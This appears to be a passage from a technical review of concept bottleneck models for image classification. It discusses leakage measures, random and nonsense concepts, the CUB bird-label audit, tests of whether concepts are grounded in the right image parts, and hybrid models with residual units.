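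Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to the model predicting the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Because the model can use the image directly, encoding extra class information in the concept scores would do little to improve its predictions. The scores average 0.0017 across 12 concepts, so no single concept can score above about 0.02, and the average cannot be masking a high score for one of them.

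A low leakage score therefore does not show that a model bases its predictions on its concepts. If a separate set of perfect concept detectors were attached to an ordinary classifier but not connected to its class output, both leakage scores would be exactly 0, yet the concepts would explain nothing about the prediction. The scores would also be 0 if the detectors gave every concept a score of 0.5 in every image. Conditional information, the impurity scores and the test with the least relevant concepts also cannot detect when a prediction bypasses the concepts, because they too measure only the concept representations.

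The result would be different under Espinosa Zarlenga's wider definition, because he counts a side channel as a representation that can leak. The energy-based model also does badly on the uncertainty reduction ratio.

The standard model shows the opposite error. Its concept scores contain some class information, about 5% of the uncertainty per concept, but rounding them did not reduce its accuracy. Its label predictor was trained on true concept labels and apparently did not use the extra information. The energy-based model had a thirtieth of the leakage, but its accuracy fell by 6 points when it predicted labels from its own concepts instead of the image.

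A label predictor may not be able to use the leaked information it receives. Skirzyński and colleagues looked for the missing foot shape in the concept embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet. A linear classifier trained on these robots could tell pointy feet from flat ones with over 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the robots in the training set was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar feet, depending on the run. The embeddings contained the information, but not in the form the label predictor had learned to use. Mutual information is the same whether or not the predictor can use the information.

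### Random directions as concepts

All these measures compare predictions with true concept values, which are usually unavailable for post-hoc concept models. These models often learn their concepts from another dataset or another AI model, and researchers have mostly judged them by task accuracy.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random directions in the feature space. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Post-hoc models with meaningful concepts, including concepts written by a language model, were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

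Srivastava and colleagues' exact result requires as many random concepts as features, but Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer may be enough. Suppose a network has 2,000 features, but its outputs for real images vary along only 50 independent directions. Then 50 random concepts are almost always enough to reconstruct all 2,000 features exactly, and the label predictor can apply the original classifier to the reconstructed features. Their proof assumes that the outputs lie in a flat subspace. For more realistic, curved shapes, they rely on a known theorem that enough random projections approximately preserve distances.

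They then tested post-hoc models on artificial images from 36 classes. Each image shows a single object with a shape, a colour and a texture. The true concepts are known for these images, so they could replace the trained label predictor with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

| Concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained label predictor | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, from the task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
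| True, from images of a very different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| From CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| From Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Label accuracy can hide faults in the concept layer because the label predictor is trained on that layer's outputs. Random labelling errors do little harm because they average out. But an AI labeller tends to repeat the same mistakes, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water, and the concept layer learns them. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. A model that learns to miss them too can still have a concept accuracy of 85%, because most concepts are absent from any one image.

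Some of the gap between the last two columns has causes other than leakage. If a model consistently swapped "red" and "blue", the correct rule would fail but a trained label predictor would adapt, even though the scores held no extra information. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore treat unfaithful concepts and leakage as separate problems. For concepts learned from another dataset, they suggest training a classifier to tell that dataset's images from the task's images, which requires no concept labels for the task. The more easily the classifier did so, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

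In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using nonsense concepts such as "yeoxs" and "psybxtfoxqxlw", and again using terms from Roman law. They attribute this to linearity, since a linear concept layer followed by a linear label predictor is equivalent to a single linear classifier. They add a non-linear step inside the concept encoder and argue that predictions must then depend on the concepts. This stops the two layers from collapsing into one but doesn't prevent leakage in general, since the encoder in the digit-parity experiment had two hidden layers and its label predictor still beat chance.

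Interventions can expose such a model if a few true labels are available. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a model on 25 CUB species with concept labels from CLIP. It identified 84.8% of the birds, but only 44.5% after they corrected its concepts. For a model trained on the annotators' original, noisy labels, correction raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. On the robots, they also tested how much of the effect came from losing the unrounded scores rather than from the corrections. With CLIP's concept labels, accuracy fell by 14.7 points when they replaced the model's scores with true values, and by 11.3 points when they replaced them with its own rounded predictions.

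## What concept accuracy shows on the CUB bird dataset

Concept models often reach about 95% concept accuracy on CUB, which could suggest that they recognise nearly every wing colour and beak shape. To check what this figure means, Saralajew and colleagues examined the concept labels, measured how well the concepts alone predict the species, and tested whether concept scores depend on the right parts of the bird.

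### One list for every photograph of a species

Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same 112 labels. In the original dataset, the labels differ between photographs, and the worker who labelled each photograph also rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). If workers marked a red crown in 30 of a species' 50 photographs, all 50 get that label after the vote, including those of brown-headed females and those in which a branch hides the head.

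The two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so they differ on about 20 of the 112 labels for an average photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found three causes: pose, obstacles and low resolution hide some concepts, the vote erases variation within a species, and the workers made mistakes. For example, one worker marked body and tail concepts in a photograph that shows only the bird's head. The workers' doubts explain little of the disagreement, since agreement rises only to 84% among the 55% of pairs they rated as definite. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept that the species list leaves out.

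Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a concept encoder that followed the evidence in each photograph would score only about 82% against the species lists. This figure is uncertain because it treats the workers' marks as the evidence. If a worker overlooks a red crown that the encoder detects, the encoder agrees with the species list but not with the worker. Models trained on the workers' marks matched those marks on 80% of pairs and the species lists on 84%. Either they averaged out some of the workers' mistakes or they partly learned to recognise the species. Still, 95% is far above both 82% and 84%, and no encoder can detect a tail that is outside the frame.

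### Looking up the concepts

An encoder can reach 95% without examining the relevant parts of the bird. It only has to recognise the species and output that species' list of concepts. If the species is right, all 112 labels are right. If it is wrong, the encoder has probably chosen a similar bird, whose list is mostly the same. Suppose the encoder names 80% of species correctly and its wrong lists share 90% of their labels with the true ones. Its concept accuracy is then

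0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%

This is higher than the 97% that Koh and colleagues reported. An encoder that classified only half of the species correctly would still score 95%.

The outputs of a trained concept embedding model fit this pattern. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the model's concept scores and compared them with the concept lists of all 200 species. The nearest list differed from the rounded scores in 3.9 labels on average and belonged to the correct species 70.5% of the time. The workers' marks, by contrast, differ from the correct species' list in about 20 labels. Bader and colleagues' altered birds provide more direct evidence, since models often kept predicting a blue jay's usual concepts after its crown was changed to yellow.

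### How well the annotations predict the species

The audit also measured how well the species can be predicted from the concepts alone, without the image. Saralajew and colleagues gave three kinds of classifier the workers' marks for each photograph. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The researchers could not use the species lists for this test because each list identifies its species.

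Many concept models exceed 70%, but this does not prove that they use something other than the concepts. The 37.5% is a reference point rather than a ceiling for several reasons:

- The marks contain errors. If a worker misses the one attribute that separates two species, the classifier has no way to tell them apart.
- A yes-or-no label omits detail. A model that sees the image can use how strongly a beak curves, which is legitimate evidence about the beak even though the strict definitions count it as leakage.
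- The training set has only 4,796 photographs, or about 24 per species. A classifier with more examples might learn to use the same marks better.

Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a band, although they do not say how wide the band is.

### Four design choices

To find out how species information gets into the concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a model with interchangeable parts. After training each version, they froze its concept scores and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the species from those scores. The probe's accuracy shows how much species information it can recover. They considered four design choices.

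In an ordinary network such as ResNet-50, a feature can depend on most or all of the photograph, so the head or the background can affect the score for "red wing". BagNet limits each feature to a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. The largest of these covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 image. The score for a concept comes from the patch that matches it best.

A standard model computes all its concept scores from one shared list of features. The alternative is to compute a separate list for each concept.

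A standard concept score multiplies a feature vector g by a concept vector w, which gives ‖w‖‖g‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Doubling the length of g doubles every score, even though the features match the concepts no better. The constrained version uses only cos θ, so the length of g doesn't affect its scores.

*Whether the task loss reaches the encoder.* It does in joint training, while the constrained version trains the encoder on concept labels alone.

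The table shows results for models trained on the species lists. All of them use only cos θ.

| Image network | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | separate | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| ResNet-50 | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
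| BagNet, 33 pixels | separate | joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Patch size has the largest effect. With ResNet-50, species can be predicted from the scores with 72% accuracy, but with 33-pixel patches this falls to 43%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that most of the species information in ResNet-50's scores comes from beyond a local patch. But the 33-pixel model also gets about 11 concepts wrong per photograph, compared with 5 for ResNet-50, and those extra mistakes would by themselves make the species harder to identify. Some concepts, such as body shape, do not fit in a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

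Joint training has a clearer effect. It raises species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowers concept accuracy by 20 points, so the task loss makes the scores better at identifying the species and worse at representing the concepts.

Sharing features lowers both kinds of accuracy, but this is probably due to the use of cos θ. One feature vector cannot point in the directions of two very different concept vectors, so "brown wing" and "striped wing" compete. No version in the table uses vector length, so the table cannot show its effect. In a separate test on a standard model, removing the effect of length cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but barely changed concept accuracy. The lengths may have carried species information, although limiting every score to between −1 and 1 may also have made training harder.

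The most constrained version's 43% is close to the 37.5% reference. Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that its scores carry about as much species information as the annotations do. The comparison is loose because the model was trained on the species lists, while the reference uses the workers' marks. When the same version was trained on the workers' marks, the probe recovered only 25%.

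Most of the species information in ResNet-50's scores does not depend on their exact values, since the probe still reached 72.6% after rounding. A probe could reach 100% without any leakage if the scores perfectly copied the species lists. The patch-size test can therefore expose poor grounding rather than leakage.

### Information behind the displayed scores

Saralajew and colleagues also fitted probes to a concept embedding model and a jointly trained soft model. They compared each model's own species accuracy with the accuracy of a probe that predicted species from the model's concept scores. For the embedding model, they fitted another probe to the embeddings.

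| Model | Training labels | Own accuracy | From embeddings | From scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings | species lists | 76.9% | 75.0% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embeddings | workers' marks | 67.5% | 68.6% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Soft, joint | species lists | 72.6% | – | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Soft, joint | workers' marks | 58.2% | – | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The embedding model trained on the workers' marks is 15 points more accurate than a probe given only its scores. A linear probe on its embeddings matches the model's accuracy, so the embeddings contain predictive information that the scores lack. Someone who inspects only the displayed scores cannot fully account for the model's predictions.

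Rounding those scores lowers accuracy by another 13 points to 38.8%, close to the reference of 37.5%. With the species lists, rounding makes almost no difference. A model trained on labels that already identify the species gains less from encoding species information in the decimals.

The soft model also beats its probe, by one to four points. Its label predictor receives only the scores, so the gap probably comes from differences in how it and the probe learned to use them.

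### Earlier tests of where concepts come from

None of these probes shows which part of the bird a score depends on. Margeloiu and colleagues had tried to find out with saliency maps, but for "leg color", all three methods they used failed to highlight the leg, in both a jointly trained model and an independently trained one. The task loss cannot be the only cause of poor grounding, because the encoder in an independent model is trained without it.

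Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, scored models on whether their saliency maps highlighted the right body part for each concept. CUB marks the position of 15 body parts in each photograph. For each concept that was present, the researchers drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the strongest point on its saliency map. The concept passed if the box contained the right part. In standard concept bottleneck models, concepts passed between 11.7% and 26.2% of the time, depending on the image network. In one photograph, removing the bird's head lowered the model's score for "grey forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

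The three lowest results, between 11.7% and 13.7%, came from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. If the images were 224 pixels wide, a common size, the box covered about 16% of the area, so a random position might have done as well. The saliency method may simply work badly on these networks.

Huang and colleagues also built a model that searches images for 2,000 learned visual patterns and predicts concepts from the best match for each. With extra losses that align features with image positions and separate concepts about different body parts, it passed between 42.4% and 70.5% of the time. These scores are not fully comparable with those of the older models, because the researchers located the new model's concepts with its own maps and the older models' concepts with saliency maps. When they blacked out the relevant part, the new model's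 concept accuracy fell more than the older models' did, which is better evidence that it relied on that part.

Blacking out parts of an image avoids the need for saliency maps. On CUB, Raman and colleagues found that hiding the relevant part of the bird changed a concept embedding model's scores by 0.035 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.034. For ProbCBM, the figures were 0.008 and 0.007. Scores should change little when an unrelated part is hidden, but such a small change after hiding the relevant part means that the model hardly uses it. The difference was larger on COCO, a set of everyday scenes where the concepts are labelled objects. Hiding the object itself changed a standard model's scores by 0.144, and hiding another object changed them by 0.095.

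Concept scores can depend on irrelevant parts of an image even when the data contains no shortcuts. Raman and colleagues also generated images in which each position held a square or a triangle, chosen independently of the others. The models predicted every concept correctly, yet the researchers could change an average concept score by at least 0.4, and by over 0.9 in seven-layer networks, by altering only pixels outside the shape it described. They searched for the most damaging changes, so the results show that these pixels can influence a score but not that they usually do.

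### The head as a stand-in

Each concept score in the audit's small-patch model comes from a single 33-pixel patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that patch was near the right body part without using a saliency map. They counted a patch as correct if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the body part's marked position. They tested only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, with the body part visible.

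| Body part | Trained on species lists | Trained on workers' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on species lists mostly uses the head, even for concepts that describe the body, wings or tail. A bird's head is often enough to identify its species, and under these labels the species determines every concept. Small patches prevent a score from combining evidence across the whole bird, but the encoder can still base the score on the wrong patch.

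Training on the workers' marks weakens this shortcut, because two birds of the same species can have different labels for the same wing. Tails and legs remain a problem because they are small and often hidden, and workers sometimes marked them when they were not visible. In a stricter test, a model is right if the patch is closer to the correct part than to another part with the same kind of attribute, and chance is 50%. The model trained on species lists was right 51.9% of the time, and the model trained on the workers' marks was right 56.9% of the time.

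Saralajew and colleagues then blurred parts of the birds to see how much this lowered the concept scores of models trained on the species lists.

| Blurred area | Fall in small-patch model's score (range −1 to 1) | Fall in embedding model's score (range 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Part the concept describes | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

On average, the small-patch model responds to the part a concept describes, but this average is misleading because the effect is much larger for the head than for other parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts describing them by only 0.135.

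The embedding model's concept scores barely change when the relevant part is blurred. This may partly be because the logistic function flattens near 1, so a fall in the logit from 5 to 3 lowers the score only from 0.99 to 0.95. But that does not explain why blurring an unrelated part has almost the same effect. Blurring the relevant part changed the model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, so it did affect the embeddings, even though the concept scores hardly reflected this.

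The two models also differ in image network and cropping, so the sizes of their responses are not directly comparable. The audit did not test how the poor grounding affects interventions.

### When concepts vary between images

If species-wide labels cause much of the poor grounding, models should do better on data where concepts appear in many combinations. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the class is the kind of poker hand, such as a pair or a flush.

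In two versions of the playing-card dataset, many different sets of cards form the same kind of hand. For most concepts, 70–80% of the positive evidence that a saliency method attributed to the cards was on the correct card. In a third version, each kind of hand always consists of the same three cards, just as each CUB species always has the same concepts. Most concept predictions in that version relied on the wrong cards. For example, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn from the labels which was which. The model did locate the four of clubs, which appeared in two hands with different cards in each.

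Concept accuracy was 99.9% or higher in all three versions, and it was highest in the one with the poorest grounding.

Furby and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in chest X-rays. Saliency maps differed between medical findings when each image had its own labels, but highlighted similar regions for every finding when all images in a class shared one fixed list. Even with image-level labels, on average less than 40% of the evidence lay inside the areas radiologists had outlined, and the fixed lists did better for some findings.

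High accuracy can also be misleading when every image has its own labels. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear detectors for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, on the features of an image network. For each kind, they then trained a second detector to recognise the first one's false positives, such as pictures without a horse that the horse detector had wrongly classified as horse pictures. The second detectors were trained without a labelled example of their object, but identified it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for guessing. Some resemblance between the two detectors was inevitable because the second was trained on the first one's errors. Even so, features that merely accompany an object were enough to achieve most of the accuracy.

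### Building the location into the model

Two recent models try to improve grounding without changing the labels. The first, *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), produces a map for every concept as part of its prediction. A pre-trained image network divides the picture into a grid, and a learned layer estimates how strongly each cell shows each concept. SL-CBM computes the concept scores from these maps and from a comparison between each concept and the whole image. A penalty encourages each cell to favour only a few concepts. The final layer is linear, so a weighted sum of the concept maps, using that layer's weights, gives a map for the class.

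The maps are closer to the model's reasoning than saliency maps computed afterwards, but they do not fully determine the scores. The whole-image comparison can use evidence from anywhere in the image, and in a transformer each cell already contains information from other cells.

Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on RIVAL-10, whose images come with outlines for 18 attributes. They compared SL-CBM with CSS, another model based on CLIP.

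| RIVAL-10 | CSS | SL-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Concept accuracy | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| Intersection over union | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Share of the map inside the outline | 39.3% | 44.6% |

SL-CBM leads on the last measure but is slightly behind on intersection over union, which also penalises a map for missing part of the outlined area. The last measure favours small maps, which SL-CBM's penalty encourages, because a map of just one cell would score 100% if that cell were correct. These results are mixed, although Zhang and colleagues write that their model surpasses the others in locality.

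On CUB, SL-CBM's task accuracy was 60.9% and its concept accuracy 83.7%, ahead of CSS and a post-hoc model. This concept accuracy is not comparable with the 95% usually reported, because Zhang and colleagues measure it differently. If a bird has 30 concepts, they take the model's 30 highest concept scores and count how many are correct. A model that gets 25 right scores 83%. The same model would score 91% on the usual measure, which also gives credit for concepts correctly marked absent, because its only errors are the five concepts it missed and the five it wrongly included.

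The evaluation on CUB used each map to mask the photograph and measured how the class probability changed. It did not compare the maps with the marked body parts. SL-CBM did best on two of the three measures. This test shows whether a map covers what the model needs to recognise the bird, not whether it covers the body part the concept names, so a map for "forked tail" could pass even if it covered the head.

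In the intervention tests on CUB, correcting concepts improved SL-CBM's predictions and worsened those of the other two models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to SL-CBM's better grounding, but its higher concept accuracy could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate the two.

### Grouping features that respond together

*Towards more holistic interpretability* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) introduces the lightweight disentangled model, which reorganises the image network's filters, the units that each respond to a visual pattern. The model averages each filter's response over the whole image and measures how strongly each pair of filters' responses correlates across a batch of images. A clustering method sorts the filters into groups, 16 of them on CUB, and an extra loss makes filters respond more alike within a group and less alike across groups. Each group is meant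 to represent one visual component, such as a wing, that the concept predictions can use.

This loss does not use location, and averaging over the image removes information about where a filter responded. Filters for black heads and black backs may therefore end up in the same group because the same species have both. The paper also includes a proof that the method limits leakage, but the proof assumes a different loss that makes concept features independent of all other features.

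On ordinary CUB photographs, grouping raised the task accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model from 60.8% to 66.2% and its concept accuracy from 92.2% to 92.9%. To test grounding, the researchers moved the birds in 200 CUB images onto unrelated backgrounds from TravelingBirds.

| Model | Task accuracy, old → new background | Concept accuracy, old → new background |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.5% → 22.5% | 92.7% → 88.2% |
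| Standard with grouping | 58.0% → 31.5% | 93.8% → 88.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 68.8% → 39.0% | 93.7% → 88.1% |
| Concept embeddings with grouping | 69.4% → 40.6% | 94.1% → 87.6% |

Grouping reduces the standard model's relative loss of task accuracy from 59.5% to 45.7%. On the new backgrounds, the model identifies 63 of the 200 birds instead of 45. The embedding model identifies about three more birds with grouping, too few to mean much.

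Huang, Lai and Yue take the smaller drop in task accuracy as evidence that the concepts are more firmly tied to the bird. If so, concept accuracy should also drop less on new backgrounds, but with grouping it drops slightly more in both models. The improvement in task accuracy may therefore come from information missing from the rounded concept predictions.

The standard model's results also show how little concept accuracy can reveal. On new backgrounds, the model misidentifies more than three quarters of the birds, yet 88% of its concept labels are correct. An encoder that only guessed the species and looked up that species' concepts would get the same two figures if the concept lists for its wrong guesses matched the correct lists on about 85% of labels.

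## Hybrid models and the dispute over harmless leakage

Even perfect concept predictions cannot supply information that the concept list leaves out. A hybrid model adds unlabelled units, called the residual, to carry this information. The model computes the concept scores ĉ and the residual z from the image, and the label predictor uses both, so the prediction is f(ĉ, z) instead of f(ĉ). In joint training, only the task loss shapes the residual, so it can encode anything that helps predict the class.

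The residual units in a hybrid model can encode the concepts themselves. Suppose a linear label predictor gives "red wing" a weight of 2 for some species. Correcting the concept's score from 0.1 to 1 raises that species' total by 1.8, which could change the prediction of a model without a residual. But if 500 residual units put another species 10 points ahead, perhaps partly by encoding wing colour, the correction would not change the prediction. Researchers disagree about whether to remove such information or accept it and control how the model uses it.

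### Separating the residual from the concepts

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tried to stop the residual from duplicating the concepts. During training, their label predictor received the true concept labels together with the residual, and the task loss adjusted the residual but not the concept scores. They compared an unrestricted residual with three ways of separating it from the concepts:

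- *Whitening* transforms all the units together to reduce the correlations between them.
- A *covariance penalty* adds up the squared covariances between concepts and residual units. As printed, the formula skips the first concept with the first unit, the second with the second and so on, although nothing makes those pairs special.
- A *mutual-information penalty* uses a small network that predicts the residual from the concepts. The penalty is high if an image's residual is much more probable given its own concepts than given another image's.

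They then tested each model with the true concepts, with the concepts of another randomly chosen image, and with a random residual. On CIFAR-100 the concepts were 20 broad categories, each containing five of the 100 classes, so knowing only the category gives 20% accuracy. The CUB models used the complete list of species-wide concepts.

| Dataset | Residual | Own predictions | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
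|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | none | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | unrestricted | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | covariance penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| CUB | none | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| CUB | unrestricted | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| CUB | whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
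| CUB | covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| CUB | mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

With an unrestricted residual, the models depend very little on their concepts. On CUB, supplying the true concepts raises accuracy from 79% to 93%, but supplying random ones lowers it only to 75%. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a gain in accuracy from correct concepts is not enough to show that a model relies on them.

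Only the mutual-information penalty changed this on CIFAR-100. A residual that contains no information about the category can still encode which of the category's five classes the image shows, for example "the third". This identifies the class when combined with the correct category, but usually gives the wrong class when combined with a random one. Whitening and the covariance penalty remove only linear relationships, which probably explains why they had so little effect.

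Even with the best method, the separation was incomplete. On CUB the concepts identify the species, so a random residual should not reduce accuracy, but it cut accuracy from 76% to 44%. When the researchers replaced the species-wide labels with the crowdworkers' noisy marks for each photograph, the penalty lowered accuracy from 76% to 73%, and supplying the true concepts then raised it by only two points. They suggest that the models learned to ignore unreliable concepts. If so, a method that forces the models to use those concepts makes them less accurate.

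Separation also does not determine how much the prediction depends on the residual. A residual that encodes only "the third of five" duplicates no concept, but a user cannot interpret it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this dependence. They replace the side channel's output with a distribution that is the same for every image and count how often the predicted class stays the same. If it stays the same for 60 of 100 images, the model's sidechannel independence score is 60%. For 1,000 test images, the bound they use puts the true score within about 4 percentage points of the measured score with 95% confidence, rather than the 2 points they state.

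Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on CelebA and on a task of adding two handwritten digits, even where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor could have worked without the side channel. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between predictions made with and without image-specific side information. In a linear model that predicts whether a face looks young, the penalty moved much of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair", while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

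The digit task showed a limit of this approach. The digits determine their sum, but a linear label predictor cannot compute it without side information, just as it could not solve XOR. With the penalty, such models became accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simpler method that randomly switches off the whole side channel during training. In Debot and Marra's comparison on CelebA, this raised the independence score less than their penalty did.

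### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need. Lists written by AI models have the same problem, since classifiers built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He also cites user studies in which people valued accuracy above interpretability, and doubts that anyone will adopt a much less accurate model to avoid leakage.

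He proposes instead to encourage what he calls benign leakage, which leaves interventions useful. He divides the representation of concept i into C̄ᵢ, the part that an intervention changes, and Rᵢ, the rest. In a hybrid model, C̄ᵢ is the concept score, and all the concepts share one residual, R. Benign leakage must meet two conditions.

*Sufficiency* means that the residual supplies what the concepts omit:

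I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

For someone who already knows the true concepts, the residual is then as informative about the class as the whole image.

*Localisation* means that the information from a concept sits where an intervention can change it:

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i stands for all concepts other than i. The changeable part must add as much information about the class, beyond the rest of the representation, as the true concept adds beyond the other true concepts.

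In the earlier example with two species, "red wing" provides 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to identify the species. A residual that always identifies the species is sufficient, because it supplies the missing 0.81 bits, but it fails localisation, because the score for "red wing" then adds nothing. Both conditions could hold if the residual identified the species in 81% of photographs and the wing colour determined it in the other 19%. Even then, correcting the wing colour would not change the predicted species for most photographs.

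To achieve sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-intervention loss to the training objective. It is the ordinary task loss, computed after the true labels have replaced every concept prediction:

L_int = average of L_task(f(c, z), y)

If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach for a given residual is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the model can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. In the example, the loss is 0.81 bits with an empty residual and 0 with a sufficient one. Independent training is the limiting case in which this loss outweighs everything else, and RandInt approximates it by correcting randomly chosen concepts during training.

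No such derivation exists for localisation, whose terms are hard to estimate. Espinosa Zarlenga instead relies on a hypothesis about training. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and with the full-intervention loss, the true value of "red wing" always appears in the same place. Reading the value there is simpler than recognising the wing colour again and encoding it in the residual.

He supports this with an experiment on an ordinary classifier that had no concept loss. He picked 22 of its units, assigned each to a CUB concept and overwrote them with the true labels when computing the full-intervention loss. Afterwards, correcting those units improved the species predictions. The units' own values had also come to track the concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8%. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher value than a random image without it,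 so 50% is chance.

The results of Zabounidis and colleagues make the hypothesis less convincing. Their label predictor always received true concepts in training, so the task loss was in effect the full-intervention loss. As Espinosa Zarlenga would predict, even the model with an unrestricted residual responded well to true concepts. But it lost only four points on CUB when it received random concepts, so the residual must have duplicated much of what the concepts contain.

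### The test with 22 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's main test used a version of CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. He compared an independently trained soft model, which he treats as practically free of leakage, with a hybrid that had 500 residual units in addition to its 22 concept scores. Both had linear label predictors. He gave the full-intervention loss a weight of 5, the value that worked best for interventions on the validation images.

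| | Independent model | Hybrid with full-intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Top five weights shared with an independent model | 4.45 | 4.31 |

For the last row, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and counted how many appeared in both models' lists. The overlap was 4.45 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting point, and 2.01 for a hybrid trained without the full-intervention loss.

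Correcting concepts improved the large hybrid only when it was trained with the new loss. Its accuracy then rose steeply, and after several corrections it surpassed the independent model with every concept corrected. The loss also made other models respond to corrections, including concept embedding models trained without RandInt. On AwA2 with nine concepts, however, a jointly trained soft model was more accurate than the independent one at first, but correcting its concepts made it worse. It has no residual, so each correction deletes the extra information in that concept's score.

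The 26-point gap in task accuracy does not isolate the effect of the missing concepts. Most of the independent model's errors seem to come from mispredicted concepts rather than missing ones, as with the hard model that Marcou and colleagues tested on a 22-concept list. The hybrid's residual can also make up for those mispredictions. This is useful, but it is a different argument for leakage from the one about incomplete lists.

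The overlap in weights is also limited evidence, because a unit's influence is its weight times its value. Residual values have no upper limit, whereas a concept score cannot exceed 1. A residual unit with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 50 adds 5 to a species' total, while a concept with a weight of 2 adds at most 2. Five hundred small weights can also add up to a large effect. The test shows that the two models rank the concepts similarly, but the hybrid could still base most of its predictions on the residual.

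### The objections to leakage

The test most directly addresses the objection about interventions. Correcting a concept score can delete extra information held in the score, as in the tumour-grade example, or conflict with a residual that has its own version of the concept, so the correction's effect is hard to predict. The CUB results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless, but they are averages, which can rise even if some corrections do harm.

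Critics object that a residual undermines the purpose of a bottleneck, which is to let people see what a prediction is based on. Two birds with identical concept scores can get different predictions for a reason that no one can read. Someone who inspects the weights may also draw false conclusions. In the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues with three random numbers, one concept appeared more important in the trained label predictor than it was in the rule that generated the data. Debot and Marra give an extreme case in which a single side unit contains the class and a linear layer copies it, so every step of the calculation is transparent but the prediction remains unexplained.

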